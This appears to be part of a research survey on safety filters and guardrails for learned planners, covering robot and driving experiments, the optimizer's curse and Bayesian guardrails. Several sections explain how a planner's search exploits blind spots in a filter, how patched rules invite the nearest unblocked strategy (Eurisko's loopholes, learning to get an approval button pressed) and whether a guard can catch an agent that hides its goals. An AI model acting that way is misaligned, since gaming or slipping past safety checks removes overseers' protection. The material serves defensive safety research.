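A filter whose errors average zero can still fail in this way. Let *m* be the distance from danger that an action leaves, with negative values meaning damage, and suppose the candidates' values of *m* are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The filter's estimate of *m* is 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability, and the filter accepts an action if the estimate is at least zero. Then 5 percent of accepted actions are dangerous, with *m* between −0.1 and 0. If the planner scores actions higher the lower their *m*, these are the highest-scoring 5 percent.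 A planner that chooses the highest-scoring of 20 accepted candidates picks a dangerous one 64 percent of the time, and with 100 candidates it does so more than 99 percent of the time.

Requiring an estimate of at least 0.1 removes every dangerous action, so the number of candidates the planner compares doesn't matter. But the filter now rejects 10 percent of the safe actions instead of 5 percent.

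### The optimizer's curse

A related effect distorts the planner's own predictions. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving planner that searches a learned world model. For each decision in simulation, the planner scores 270 candidate action sequences, each covering the next 1.6 seconds. The score is the predicted reward minus a penalty for predicted collision risk.

Let *J(a)* be the score that the model predicts for candidate *a*, and *J*\*(*a*) its true score. The error is *e(a)* = *J(a)* − *J*\*(*a*). The planner chooses the candidate *â* with the highest predicted score, while *a*\* is the candidate with the highest true score. Suppose the model is unbiased, so that for any fixed candidate the error averages zero over the randomness of training. Then

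E[*e(â)*] ≥ E[*J*\*(*a*\*) − *J*\*(*â*)] ≥ 0

where E is the average. In words, the planner on average overestimates the candidate it chooses, by at least as much as it loses by not choosing the best one. The proof is short. The chosen candidate's predicted score is at least as high as the predicted score of *a*\*. The latter is correct on average, because *a*\* doesn't depend on the model. So the average predicted score of the choice is at least the true score of the best candidate, and its true score can only be lower. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

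For example, suppose candidate A is worth 10 and the model predicts this exactly. Candidate B is worth 9, but the training data contain little like it, so the prediction is 3 too high or 3 too low with equal probability. The errors on B average to zero, but the planner chooses B only when the model scores it at 12. On average, the planner therefore overestimates its choice by 1.5 and gets 0.5 less than if it had always chosen A.

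Qu and colleagues also prove that the loss is never more than *e(â)* − *e*(*a*\*), so a model may be wrong about most actions without harm if it is accurate about the best one and the one the planner chooses. They try to reduce its errors on those two actions by training on simulated failures and then on the planner's own driving. On 76 simulated routes, the second step raised the driving score by 0.07 and reduced every type of collision. This fits the theory but doesn't isolate the effect of the curse, since more data can help for other reasons.

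### A model that passes its test and loses

A test on random actions can miss an error that matters in skilled use. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies this with game-playing programs. A language model receives the rules of a game and some sample games and writes a program that simulates the game. The program must reproduce every move in a sample of random games before a planner uses it to search for good moves.

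The main test used a chess-like game on a five-by-five board, in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if both generals survive to the 100-move limit, the player with more pieces wins. The language model did not receive this rule, which decided 76 of 3,000 random games (2.5 percent) but about half of the games between competent planners.

A program without the rule can pass the test perfectly if no random game in the sample ends that way. If a game reveals the rule with probability *r*, the chance that *N* independent games all miss it is (1 − *r*)^*N*. For *r* = 0.0253, this is 36 percent with the 40 games used here and would be 0.6 percent with 200.

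To measure the effect of the missing rule alone, Aguilar Martín used a hand-written program that was correct in every other way. A planner using it scored 0.404 per game against an opponent with the true rules, counting a draw as half a win. The baseline score, when both planners had the true rules, was 0.495. Each figure comes from 2,400 games. The program was still at least 98 percent accurate on the positions its planner visited.

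The language model wrote 20 programs without the rule, and nine passed. None of those nine had been tested on a game that the rule decided. The nine scored 0.345 on average, lower than the hand-written program, perhaps because they had other faults. Programs written from the complete rules scored 0.471.

A second game, Beacon, has hidden information, so the planner must work out which hidden states are possible. Aguilar Martín built a faulty program for it that matched the true game in all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, yet lost every game it played. Replacing one of the random games with a game played by a competent planner exposed the fault.

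Aguilar Martín designed both games to produce this failure. It did not appear in three smaller studies with complete rules, including one of the chess-like game without the extra rule. In those studies, every program that passed was also right, or almost entirely right, in the positions a competent planner reached. For tic-tac-toe, a check of all 5,478 reachable positions found no error that could affect the search. In Connect Four, random play often triggered any added rule that mattered to a skilled player. The test fails only when skilled play regularly reaches situations that random play almost never does.

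### A stronger search that did no worse

If search finds a model's errors, a more effective search should find more of them. Younger (2026) checked this in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, using simulations of a small robot that had to reach goals without entering hazards. Two planners drew thousands of random action sequences, scored them in a learned world model and drew more near the best ones. A third started from a plan found with a much smaller sample, then adjusted it using the model's gradients, which show how to change each action to improve the predicted result.

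For each executed plan, Younger compared the return the model predicted with the return the robot received. Every planner's predictions were too high by about 2. With plans of 30 steps, the average excess ranged from 2.41 to 2.56. The gradient planner's excess did not differ clearly from that of the sampling planners, so there was no sign that it exploited the model more than they did. A fourth planner, which used gradients without starting from a sampled plan, had the largest excess at 20 and 30 steps, but not at 10.

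These results don't rule out the optimizer's curse, which applies to sampling planners too. They also can't measure it, because the training method was designed to make the model estimate an above-average return. Each action had only two components, so random sampling could cover the possibilities well. In a larger space, gradients might matter more.

The same experiments also used a learned safety check, a barrier function that every planner had to satisfy at each step of its plan. The planners were therefore searching directly for actions that this function would accept, but it missed few of the violations. For each planner, 93 to 98 percent of violations came soon after a plan that had already failed the check, and the system had no backup policy for such cases. In 720 episodes, the gradient planner with a sampled start had 12 violations without such a warning, and the two sampling planners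 had 7 and 13 when they used about as much computing time. Search does not automatically find many false acceptances, though this barrier function had learned from recorded violations and from direct measurements of the distance to the nearest hazard, which many filters lack.

### From the planner's own model to a separate filter

All three studies concern planners that search their own models, whereas a filter usually has a separate model. The optimizer's curse inflates the quantity that a planner maximizes, but a planner normally needs the filter's estimate of safety only to pass a threshold, not to be as high as possible.

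A planner's search will exploit a separate filter's errors only if it includes dangerous actions that the filter permits and the planner's own model ranks some of them near the top. The planner's reward must also leave out the danger, or its model must fail to predict it. If the planner's model accounts for the wet road and its reward penalizes crashes, it will brake in time, whatever the filter permits. But if the reward includes only travel time, because the designer leaves safety to the filter, the planner's more accurate model of the road does nothing to prevent the crash.

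Giving the filter its own model helps against shared errors like the one about the bridge. But even separately built models can fail together, because the planner's objective favors late braking and short routes regardless of how the filter was built.

Aguilar Martín makes this more precise by proving that a faulty game model can change a planner's expected score by at most the probability that its search ever uses the model where the model is wrong. The argument also works for filters. If the same planner runs twice with the same random events, once with the real filter and once with a filter that differs only by being correct in the blind spot, the two runs are identical until the planner first submits an action from the blind spot. So the filter's error can raise the probability of an accident by at most the probability that the planner ever submits such an action.

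A test should therefore estimate how often this planner enters the blind spot, which random proposals don't measure. Suppose random proposals enter it in one run out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 random runs would miss it about 90 percent of the time. If the real planner enters it in half of its runs, a test of ten runs with that planner would miss it about once in a thousand times. The designer has to repeat the test whenever the planner changes, and a planner that trains under the filter changes continually. Worst-case bounds avoid this problem.

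### The nearest unblocked strategy

AI alignment researchers have long argued that a designer who discovers a false acceptance may achieve little by adding a rule to block it. If the designer forbids the harmful action that a search ranks highest, the next choice is likely to be a very similar action that the rule doesn't cover, which researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy. Suppose a cleaning robot works fast and breaks a white vase. The designer forbids breaking white vases, and the robot then breaks a blue one.

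The argument applies to systems that choose actions by their results, because whatever makes a blocked action attractive to them also makes similar actions attractive. It also assumes a setting too complicated for anyone to list all those actions, such as all the ways to break something valuable in a house. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a designer can forbid the center square and be certain that no other square counts as the center.

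An early case is Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat used to design fleets for a naval wargame tournament. The rules required each fleet to hold back some of its tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as the tenders and swapped them with damaged ships at the front. The organizers changed the rules to make swapping slower, but the changes created more loopholes than they closed. In one, a fleet could sink its own damaged ship so that it wouldn't slow the others.

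A few patches may change little, as the earlier arithmetic shows. If 1 percent of the actions the filter accepts are dangerous, and these score higher than the safe ones, a planner with 500 candidates picks a dangerous action 99 percent of the time. Blocking half of the dangerous actions lowers this only to 92 percent. Blocking 90 percent of them lowers it to about 40 percent, and the designer has to block 99 percent to get it down to 5 percent.

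One answer is to treat the patches as examples of a general rule. After rules about white, blue and red vases, the system should infer that it must not break any vase, and perhaps that it should not damage other things either. But several general rules can fit the same patches, and the simplest may be the wrong one. For instance, if people signal approval by pressing a button, a system may learn to get the button pressed.

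Aguilar Martín's experiments are a small test of whether a language model can infer a rule from examples. After a program had passed despite missing the extra rule, the model received game moves that revealed the rule. Neither a small nor a large GPT-5.4 model recovered it, even from 54 real examples and 12 rounds of correction. When the instructions stated the rule, the small model wrote it into the program at once. These experiments covered one rule in one game, and models have improved since, but they show that patches alone may fail to convey even a simple rule.

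Another answer is to list the actions the system may take, instead of those it may not. A planner restricted to a few well-understood actions has fewer unblocked neighboring actions to switch to, but it also loses every useful action that nobody thought to permit.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and the most cautious plausible theory

Guaranteed Safe AI, a research program that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, aims to show that an AI system is safe before it acts, instead of blocking failures as they turn up. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the program as a combination of a world model, a safety specification that defines unacceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks whether an action or a policy violates the specification.

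Critics doubt that anyone can write a complete enough model of the physical world, or a definition of harm without gaps. A proof about the model wouldn't cover anything the model leaves out, so a capable planner could still find actions that are safe according to the proof but harmful in reality. Supporters answer that the world model can be incomplete and uncertain. It can be a probability distribution over competing hypotheses, and the guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm. The same distribution can include uncertainty about what people mean by harm.

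Bengio and colleagues develop a verifier of this kind and compare it to a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions can hide the danger if the correct member is in the minority. To be sure it doesn't underestimate the risk, the committee has to use the prediction of the member who expects the most harm. Some theories are less plausible than others, so the verifier needs a rule for which ones to take seriously.

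The method starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it with Bayes' rule as data arrive. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. The guardrail, the paper's term for a safety filter, rejects an action if the probability of harm under any remaining theory exceeds a threshold.

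Suppose four theories have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, and they assign an action harm probabilities of 0, 0.01, 0.9 and 0. The weighted average is 7.5 percent, so a guardrail that applies a 10 percent threshold to the average accepts the action. The third theory has 8.2 percent (0.08/0.98) of the combined probability of the top three. With α = 0.05, it stays on the list and the cautious guardrail rejects the action. With α = 0.1, the theory drops out and the cautious guardrail accepts the action.

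Let *P* be the prior probability of the true theory and δ the chance of failure the designer will tolerate. By the theorem, if α is less than δ*P*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never leaves the list. The highest prediction on the list is then at least as high as the true probability of harm, for every action at all times. Like the probabilistic tube that covers all states and actions at once, this guarantee holds whatever a planner selects. It also holds when the data depend on the planner's earlier choices.

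A simpler version in the same paper uses only the theory for which probability times predicted harm is greatest. After enough data, the harm that theory predicts is also at least as great as the true risk. But the theorem requires independent observations from one fixed distribution, and a planner that keeps changing its behavior breaks that assumption. The theorem also gives no number for how many observations are enough.

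Bengio and colleagues tested both versions on a problem where an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with random rewards. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the system exploded and the episode ended. The agent preferred actions with higher expected rewards, so it tended to choose the dangerous ones. Its rewards depended on ten hidden yes-or-no values, giving 1,024 possible theories with equal prior probability. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

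With α near zero, explosions were rare, but the guardrail rejected almost every action and the agent earned little reward. With α near one, the guardrail rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that used the average prediction. The simpler version was about as cautious as the full one with a small α. The theorem partly explains the low reward, because a 95 percent guarantee with 1,024 equally likely theories requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, and the guardrail can then reject an action because of even a very improbable theory.

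A guardrail that used the true theory also failed often when it allowed a 10 percent risk at each step. Over twenty-five steps, that risk adds up to a 93 percent chance of an explosion. A designer therefore has to set the threshold for a whole run rather than for a single action.

The theorem assumes that the guardrail's candidate theories include the true one. A crude filter may leave it out. Updating then favors the theories that best predict the observations, and these may all be wrong about harm. The rule works better when the true theory is included but the observations cannot identify it. If two theories predict the same observations and differ only about harm, as with an unstable hidden state, no data will change their relative probability. The guardrail keeps rejecting the action as long as the pessimistic theory stays plausible enough.

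The calculation must also be exact, which is impossible for large sets of theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate it, but they say that ensuring an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the resulting risk estimate is an open problem. The planner's search can again select for errors, this time by favoring actions whose risk the network underestimates.

### How capable a guard must be

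*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), proposes a much more capable guard called Scientist AI. Its world model would generate theories to explain data, and a second component would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The researchers would train it to explain observations rather than pursue goals, so that it would have no reason to deceive its users or let a dangerous action through.

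As a guardrail, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and block the action if that probability was too high. It would also reject requests based on nearly impossible assumptions, because a conditional probability is undefined when its condition has zero probability, and estimates become unreliable close to zero, where a planner might find loopholes. Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting existing language models until such a system exists, though they describe these models as imperfect for the purpose. They also write that more research is needed to find out whether the guard could guarantee safety against an agent that hides its goals.

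Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that the Scientist AI proposal acknowledges that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. They ask why anyone would then use the untrusted system, since the guard would be about as capable and probably cost about as much to run. They also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some language models can be given harmful requests that no much weaker filter can reliably detect.

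One reason to keep both systems is that estimating a plan's risk is a different job from making the plan and carrying it out. The proposal relies on this difference, because a guard without goals should be easier to trust than an agent that has them. But Bengio and colleagues partly accept the objection. They expect stronger guarantees to also require limits on how developers build the agent, and they suggest turning Scientist AI itself into the agent, with its own guardrails.

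A filter needs to be about as intelligent as the planner only if safety depends on the filter accurately predicting the consequences of each action. The simple shield on the hot-water tank works even against a far more capable learner, because an engineer can work out everything the valves can do. For an agent that writes software or negotiates with people, nobody knows how to write a model that is equally complete and still allows useful work.

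## Robot experiments with a wrong or coarse filter model

A soft bag of candy can behave in too many ways to list when a robot lifts it, so a filter that prevents spills has to learn its model from data. Nakamura and colleagues built such a filter, called a latent safety filter, by applying reachability analysis to the latents of a world model. A classifier marks the latents in which a failure has already happened. The filter learns a value function and a backup policy by trial and error inside the world model's predictions. The backup policy takes over if the value of the predicted next latent is at or below a small threshold.

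On a simulated car whose true safe set is known, this filter did nearly as well as one that received the car's exact state. It wrongly rated 0.3 percent of states as safe and 2.1 percent as unsafe. From 250 starting states where a collision was still avoidable, the car avoided it 240 times with this filter and 246 times with the filter that received the exact state. However, the training data covered every action, and the car moved in the test exactly as it had in training.

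### Disagreement as a warning signal

Errors in the world model carry over into the value function. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* tries to detect those errors with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data. As in the filter of Frauenknecht and colleagues, disagreement between the networks is a sign of sparse data. Each network predicts the next latent as a bell curve with a mean and a spread.

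The filter measures disagreement as the entropy of the networks' averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. (Entropy is a measure of how spread out a prediction is.) For two networks that predict a single number with the same standard deviation *s* and with means a distance *d* apart, the measure used in the paper works out to

ln[2/(1 + e^(−*d*²/4*s*²))]

This is 0 when the two predictions coincide, 0.38 when their means are 2*s* apart, and never more than 0.69. The true outcome does not appear in the formula, so two networks that make the same mistake score zero.

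The filter counts any transition whose disagreement exceeds a threshold as a failure, so the value function learns to avoid it. The threshold is set by conformal prediction on held-out runs, which limits how often the filter flags a familiar transition as unfamiliar. It can't limit how many bad predictions the filter misses, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar transitions.

In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The test covered 1,000 starting positions.

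| | No filter | Latent safety filter | With disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded safely | 58% | 68% | 72% |
| Failed | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Ran out of time | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Filter in control | 0% | 7% | 38% |

The filter with the disagreement signal also let fewer towers fall when a real arm replayed 50 recorded Jenga runs that had ended in a collapse. But the paper warns that a world model can be wrong even where its inputs look familiar.

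### A car on a slippery patch

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 simulated runs of a car, then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The original latent safety filter and the version with the disagreement signal both reacted too late, and the car hit an obstacle.

The ensemble takes the current latent and the action as input. Both resembled the training data, and only the outcome had changed. Every network had learned the same speed from the same data, so their predictions still agreed. When Cao and Bansal mapped the disagreement over positions and headings, they found no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the zone.

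A filter that adjusts its own threshold also failed. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) bases the adjustment on how consistent the filter's value estimates are. The filter estimates the safety of an action, then makes a second estimate from the state that follows. If the first estimate was higher, the filter was too optimistic, and it uses the difference to adjust the threshold. On the slippery patch, this difference stayed at zero for several steps because the second estimate was no lower than the first. Both estimates came from networks trained inside the same wrong world model, so they could be consistent with each other even while the car moved much faster than predicted.

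### Adapting to the observed error

Cao and Bansal use an error that the robot can observe, which is the distance between the latent the world model predicted and the latent the encoder produces from the new camera image. After each step, the filter adds this distance to a record of earlier errors and takes a high quantile of that record as a radius. It then predicts the latent that would follow the planner's proposed action and searches the ball of that radius around the prediction for the latent with the lowest safety value. If that value is at or below the threshold, the backup policy takes over.

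Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès published in 2021, decides which quantile to use. At step *t* the radius is the 1 − α*ₜ* quantile of the recorded errors. After each step, the filter updates

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + λ(α − err*ₜ*)

Here α is the target share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius, λ is the speed of adaptation, and err*ₜ* is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal use α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, so an error outside the radius lowers α*ₜ* by 0.04 and an error inside it raises α*ₜ* by 0.01. Three errors in a row outside the radius lower α*ₜ* from 0.2 to 0.08, which moves the radius from the 80th to the 92nd percentile of the record. The record also now contains larger errors, which enlarges the radius further.

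After five misses in a row, α*ₜ* would reach zero and the radius would become infinite, so the method needs an upper limit on the radius. For the simulated arm described below, Cao and Bansal took 100 recorded runs, found the error that 90 percent of each run's steps stayed below, and set the limit at the 95th percentile of those 100 values. The filter starts at this limit because it has no record yet, and it relaxes as data come in. When the car entered the slippery zone, the observed error jumped, the ball grew, and the backup policy steered the car past the obstacle.

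Huriot and colleagues also use adaptive conformal inference. The two filters differ in the error they feed into it.

### The coverage theorem

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the observed error exceeds the radius in a run of *T* steps. With probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of such steps is at most

α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(*T*λ)

α_traj and α_cal are the tolerances used in setting the upper limit on the radius, 0.1 and 0.05 for the simulated arm. The bound is then 0.3 + 17/*T*, or 47 percent of steps in a run of 100 and 32 percent in a run of 1,000. On the real arm, both tolerances were 0.25. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, the theorem therefore promises, with 75 percent probability, that the error exceeds the radius on no more than 56 percent of steps.

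This guarantee is weak, and it covers prediction error rather than safety. The steps on which the error exceeds the radius could all fall in the seconds before a collision. A step on which the error stays inside the radius may still be dangerous, because the ball allows for error only in the next latent. After that, the value function assumes that the car moves as it did in training. For example, a car turning at 1.25 radians per second follows a circle of radius 0.8 m at 1 m/s, but 1.2 m at 1.5 m/s. The theorem also requires the new run to resemble the calibration runs, and Cao and Bansal point out that the filter's interventions can violate this requirement. They describe the method as reactive and claim no formal guarantee of safety.

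The observed error gives more warning of some hazards than others. The car on the slippery patch speeds up at once, but on the wet road the error appears only when the car brakes, and by then it is too late to stop. Some failures give no warning. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* describes a bottle that may or may not be full. Until the bottle spills, nothing in the camera images contradicts a prediction that it is empty.

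### Results on an arm

Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a simulated arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. With only the world model's ordinary errors, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others'. They then made the world model wrong by doubling or halving the time step it assumed, or by giving it images two or four steps old. Under these conditions, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the original latent filter or the one by Huriot and colleagues. The ensemble filter had the fewest failures, but it often drove the arm into states it rated as unfamiliar and left it stuck there. Its networks disagreed a lot in this more complicated task, which made it overreact, although it had reacted too little to the slippery patch.

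In the hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a trash can. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes with each of the four filters under each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. When conditions matched the training data, every filter rescued many of the failing runs. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the ensemble filter and the filter based on observed error still rescued many, while the other two mostly failed. The ensemble receives the action as an input, and a violent jerk is an unusual action. When the images were delayed by ten steps (two thirds of a second), each image still looked ordinary, and the ensemble's disagreement stayed low. In this condition, the filter based on observed error rescued twice as many runs as the next best filter.

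Its search for the worst latent raised the computing time per step from about 18 to 40 milliseconds, within the 67 available. The hardware test used recorded actions, which could not change in response to the filter, so it doesn't show what happens when a planner keeps working against the filter.

### Why the ensemble agreed

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested ensemble disagreement separately from any filter, in a simulation where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. They made the floor slippery partway through, so the block kept sliding after the pusher stopped. The world model's error in the block's position rose to 2.79 times its normal value, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal value. An alarm set to go off in 5 percent of normal runs went off in only 2 percent of the slippery ones. Changing only the lighting raised disagreement by 13 percent, more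 than any physical change did. The observed prediction error, which is the signal Cao and Bansal use, doubled on the slippery floor.

To find out why, Khan and Šiljak removed information about the block's motion from the networks' input. Each prediction normally uses the current image and two earlier ones, which together show how the block is moving. The researchers replaced the earlier images with copies of the current one. The predictions were hardly any worse, even on the slippery floor, so the networks had not been using the block's motion. In the training data, the block moved only while the robot pushed it, and friction never varied, so the current image and the robot's action were almost enough to predict the next image.

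Only the block's motion reveals how slippery the floor is. If all the networks ignore this motion, their predictions have no reason to differ, so Khan and Šiljak expect that a larger or more varied ensemble would not help, though they have not tested this. Their ensemble had only three members, trained about 5 percent as much as the published model, but the published model also ignored the block's motion.

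Disagreement was more useful under training conditions. One step ahead, its rank correlation with the real error was 0.56, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. By 15 steps ahead, it had fallen to 0.22. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) also found that disagreement tracked error better under familiar conditions. The correlation was 0.68 with actions from a trained policy but only 0.03 with random actions. In a different kind of world model, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that long predictions drift toward familiar latent states, where disagreement shrinks even as the error grows.

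### When the filter's corrections cause the crash

A filter with a wrong model can cause worse problems than a missed danger. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) simulated a small race car on 200 cluttered tracks. One filter used a hand-written barrier function for a kinematic model, which leaves out tire slip and the lag of the motor and steering. The other used a model of the car's motion learned from data, and counted a state as safe only if at least one of 22 emergency maneuvers would avoid a crash from it.

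| Runs out of 200 | Planner alone | Kinematic filter | Learned filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe at 3.5 m/s | 1 | 58 | 0 |
| Unsafe at 4.0 m/s | 12 | 70 | 0 |
| Reached the goal at 4.0 m/s | 168 | 55 | 169 |

The planner was mostly safe, but the kinematic filter corrected it with maneuvers that would have been safe only if the car responded as the filter's model predicted. At 4 m/s, these corrections made unsafe runs almost six times as common.

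Vamsi and colleagues then lowered the friction on 16 of the tracks without retraining anything. The learned filter had been trained at a friction of 1.0. At 0.85, the planner alone was unsafe on 3 tracks and the filtered car on none. At 0.70, the planner alone was unsafe on 7 tracks and the filtered car on 1. The filtered car also reached the goal more often. At 0.85 it did so on 13 tracks, compared with 10 for the planner alone, and at 0.70 on 11, compared with 6.

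One possible explanation is the filter's built-in margin. The filter limits sideways acceleration to 0.8 *g*, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. That is 80 percent of what the tires can deliver at a friction of 1.0. The tires can still deliver that much at 0.85 but not at 0.70, where the filter may command turns that the car can't make.

Sixteen tracks are too few to confirm this, or even to establish the benefit. The difference at 0.70 has a p-value of 0.07, so chance alone would produce one at least as large about 7 percent of the time. If Vamsi and colleagues used the same paired test as in their main comparison, that value also implies that the filtered car's one unsafe run was on a track where the planner alone was safe. The filter's barrier conditions are also soft constraints, and it relaxed them on about 1 percent of steps at low friction, compared with 0.16 percent at normal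 friction.

Speed limited the filter more clearly than friction did. At 6 m/s the front tires reached the limit of their grip, the predicted effect of steering on the barrier function changed sign, and the filter steered the car into the wall.

### When missing data makes a filter too cautious

Nakamura and colleagues trained another filter for their simulated car on data without any right turns. It became too cautious, rating states as unsafe when a right turn was the only way to avoid a collision.

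The safety value of a state depends on the best action available there. If the filter's model leaves out some of the robot's abilities, fewer actions are available, which can lower the value but not raise it. If the model leaves out an outside effect on the robot, such as sliding, the filter overestimates the value. Leaving out an action is harmless only if the filter doesn't treat that action as a way to stay safe. A world model with no data on right turns might wrongly predict that a right turn takes the car to safety, and the filter would then rely on a maneuver that doesn't work.

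An outdated position can also make a filter block a safe action. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), a filter keeps a robot from touching the wrong parts of electrical equipment. The robot made no unintended contact while the filter's geometry matched the scene. But when the simulated equipment was turned by 5 degrees and the filter's geometry was not updated, the robot could no longer press the switch.

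### How much a coarse latent costs

A filter can predict motion well and still lack the information to tell a safe action from a dangerous one. If its encoder discards an obstacle's position, scenes with the obstacle in different places fall on the same fiber. In their study of conservatism, Mootz and colleagues measure the effect of this lost information with a quantity they call the overlap.

They start from recorded actions, each labeled safe or dangerous by its outcome, and group similar actions taken at similar latents into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one dangerous action. Here is a small example with 100 safe and 20 dangerous actions.

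| Cell | Safe actions | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 15 | 9 |
| D | 5 | 10 |

Cells B, C and D contain dangerous actions, and 50 of the 100 safe actions lie in them, so the overlap is 50 percent.

Mootz and colleagues prove that a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe actions if it accepts none of the recorded dangerous ones. It must refuse every cell that contains a recorded dangerous action, including all the safe actions in that cell. A filter that refuses exactly those cells reaches the minimum.

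In the example, a filter that may accept one dangerous action in 20 can accept the actions in cell B, which lowers its refusals from 50 to 20 percent. An encoder that discarded the difference between A and B would merge them, and the overlap would rise to 100 percent. The overlap also depends on cell size. If every action had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder, so comparing encoders makes sense only when their cells are equal in number.

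### Three places to put the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three designs in a simulated maze. A planner pushes a ball toward a goal, and a block stands in a different place in each episode. The encoder receives camera images and the ball's position and speed, but only the images show the block.

In one design, the filter is a classifier that takes the planner's latent as input. In another, the world model is also trained on the safety labels, so the planner and filter share a latent trained for both purposes. The last design leaves the planner's world model unchanged and gives the filter a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels. All three designs used the same planner. Each filter's threshold was set by conformal prediction so that the filter would accept about 2 percent of dangerous actions.

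| | No filter | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | – | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | – | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Block-related dangers accepted | – | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Reachable goals reached | 72% | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Episodes ending at a wall | 37% | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Episodes ending at the block | 11% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

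With the separate encoder, the filter refused about half as many safe actions and did not reduce the number of goals the planner reached. But it allowed more wall contacts than the other two filters, which prevented contacts largely by stopping the ball. Those two filters stopped the planner short in 61 and 68 percent of the episodes with a reachable goal, compared with 22 percent for the filter with the separate encoder.

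To test whether each latent encoded the block's position, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in that position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. The jointly trained latent distinguished 10 percent of the pairs, and the separate encoder distinguished 86 percent. The block was visible in the images given to the planner's encoder, but the encoder's training did little to make it retain the block's position. Adding safety labels to that training changed little.

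The filter on the planner's latent accepted 15 percent of the dangerous actions that involved the block. It still met its 2 percent target because the target is an average over all dangerous actions, and most of them involved walls. The target also applies only to random actions like those in the calibration data, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to a planner's proposals for future work.

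These results come from one maze and one world model. The separate encoder also had a different network architecture from the other two, which may account for part of its advantage.

### A filter with an exact simulator

Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, asked how much a filter could achieve with a perfect model. The planners were vision-language-action policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The robots existed only in a simulator, so Bolla could use an exact copy of it as the filter's model.

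At each decision, the filter simulates the policy's proposed half second of movement. If the proposal would break a safety rule, such as pushing a bystander object more than 5 mm or pressing with more than 200 newtons, the filter simulates 15 other movements drawn from the same policy and picks the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 are unsafe, it also tries two short lifting motions.

Bolla tested eight combinations of policy and benchmark, and the share of safe episodes rose in all of them, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. On LIBERO-10, a set of tabletop tasks, it rose from 70.5 to 94 percent for the policy π0.5, while task success fell from 88 to 83 percent. An exact model could not make every episode safe, partly because often none of the movements sampled from the policy was safe. On LIBERO-10, this happened in 44 percent of the decisions where the proposed movement was unsafe,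 even with 64 samples.

Bolla then shifted the objects in the filter's copy by small random amounts. With a median error of 3.18 mm, the filter lost 34 percent of its safety gain on LIBERO-10 and 70 percent on LIBERO-Spatial, another set of tasks. Part of this loss came from the 5 mm rule, because an object already shifted past the limit in the filter's copy could not trigger a new violation. When Bolla removed this effect, the losses fell to 21 and 39 percent.

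The filter could still recognize dangerous proposals at errors well beyond the point where it stopped choosing well between alternatives. On LIBERO-Spatial, with a median error of 2.35 mm, it rated a dangerous proposal as riskier than a safe one 95 percent of the time. But when the proposal was unsafe and safe alternatives existed, it picked a safe one only 61 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the exact copy and 28 percent for random choice.

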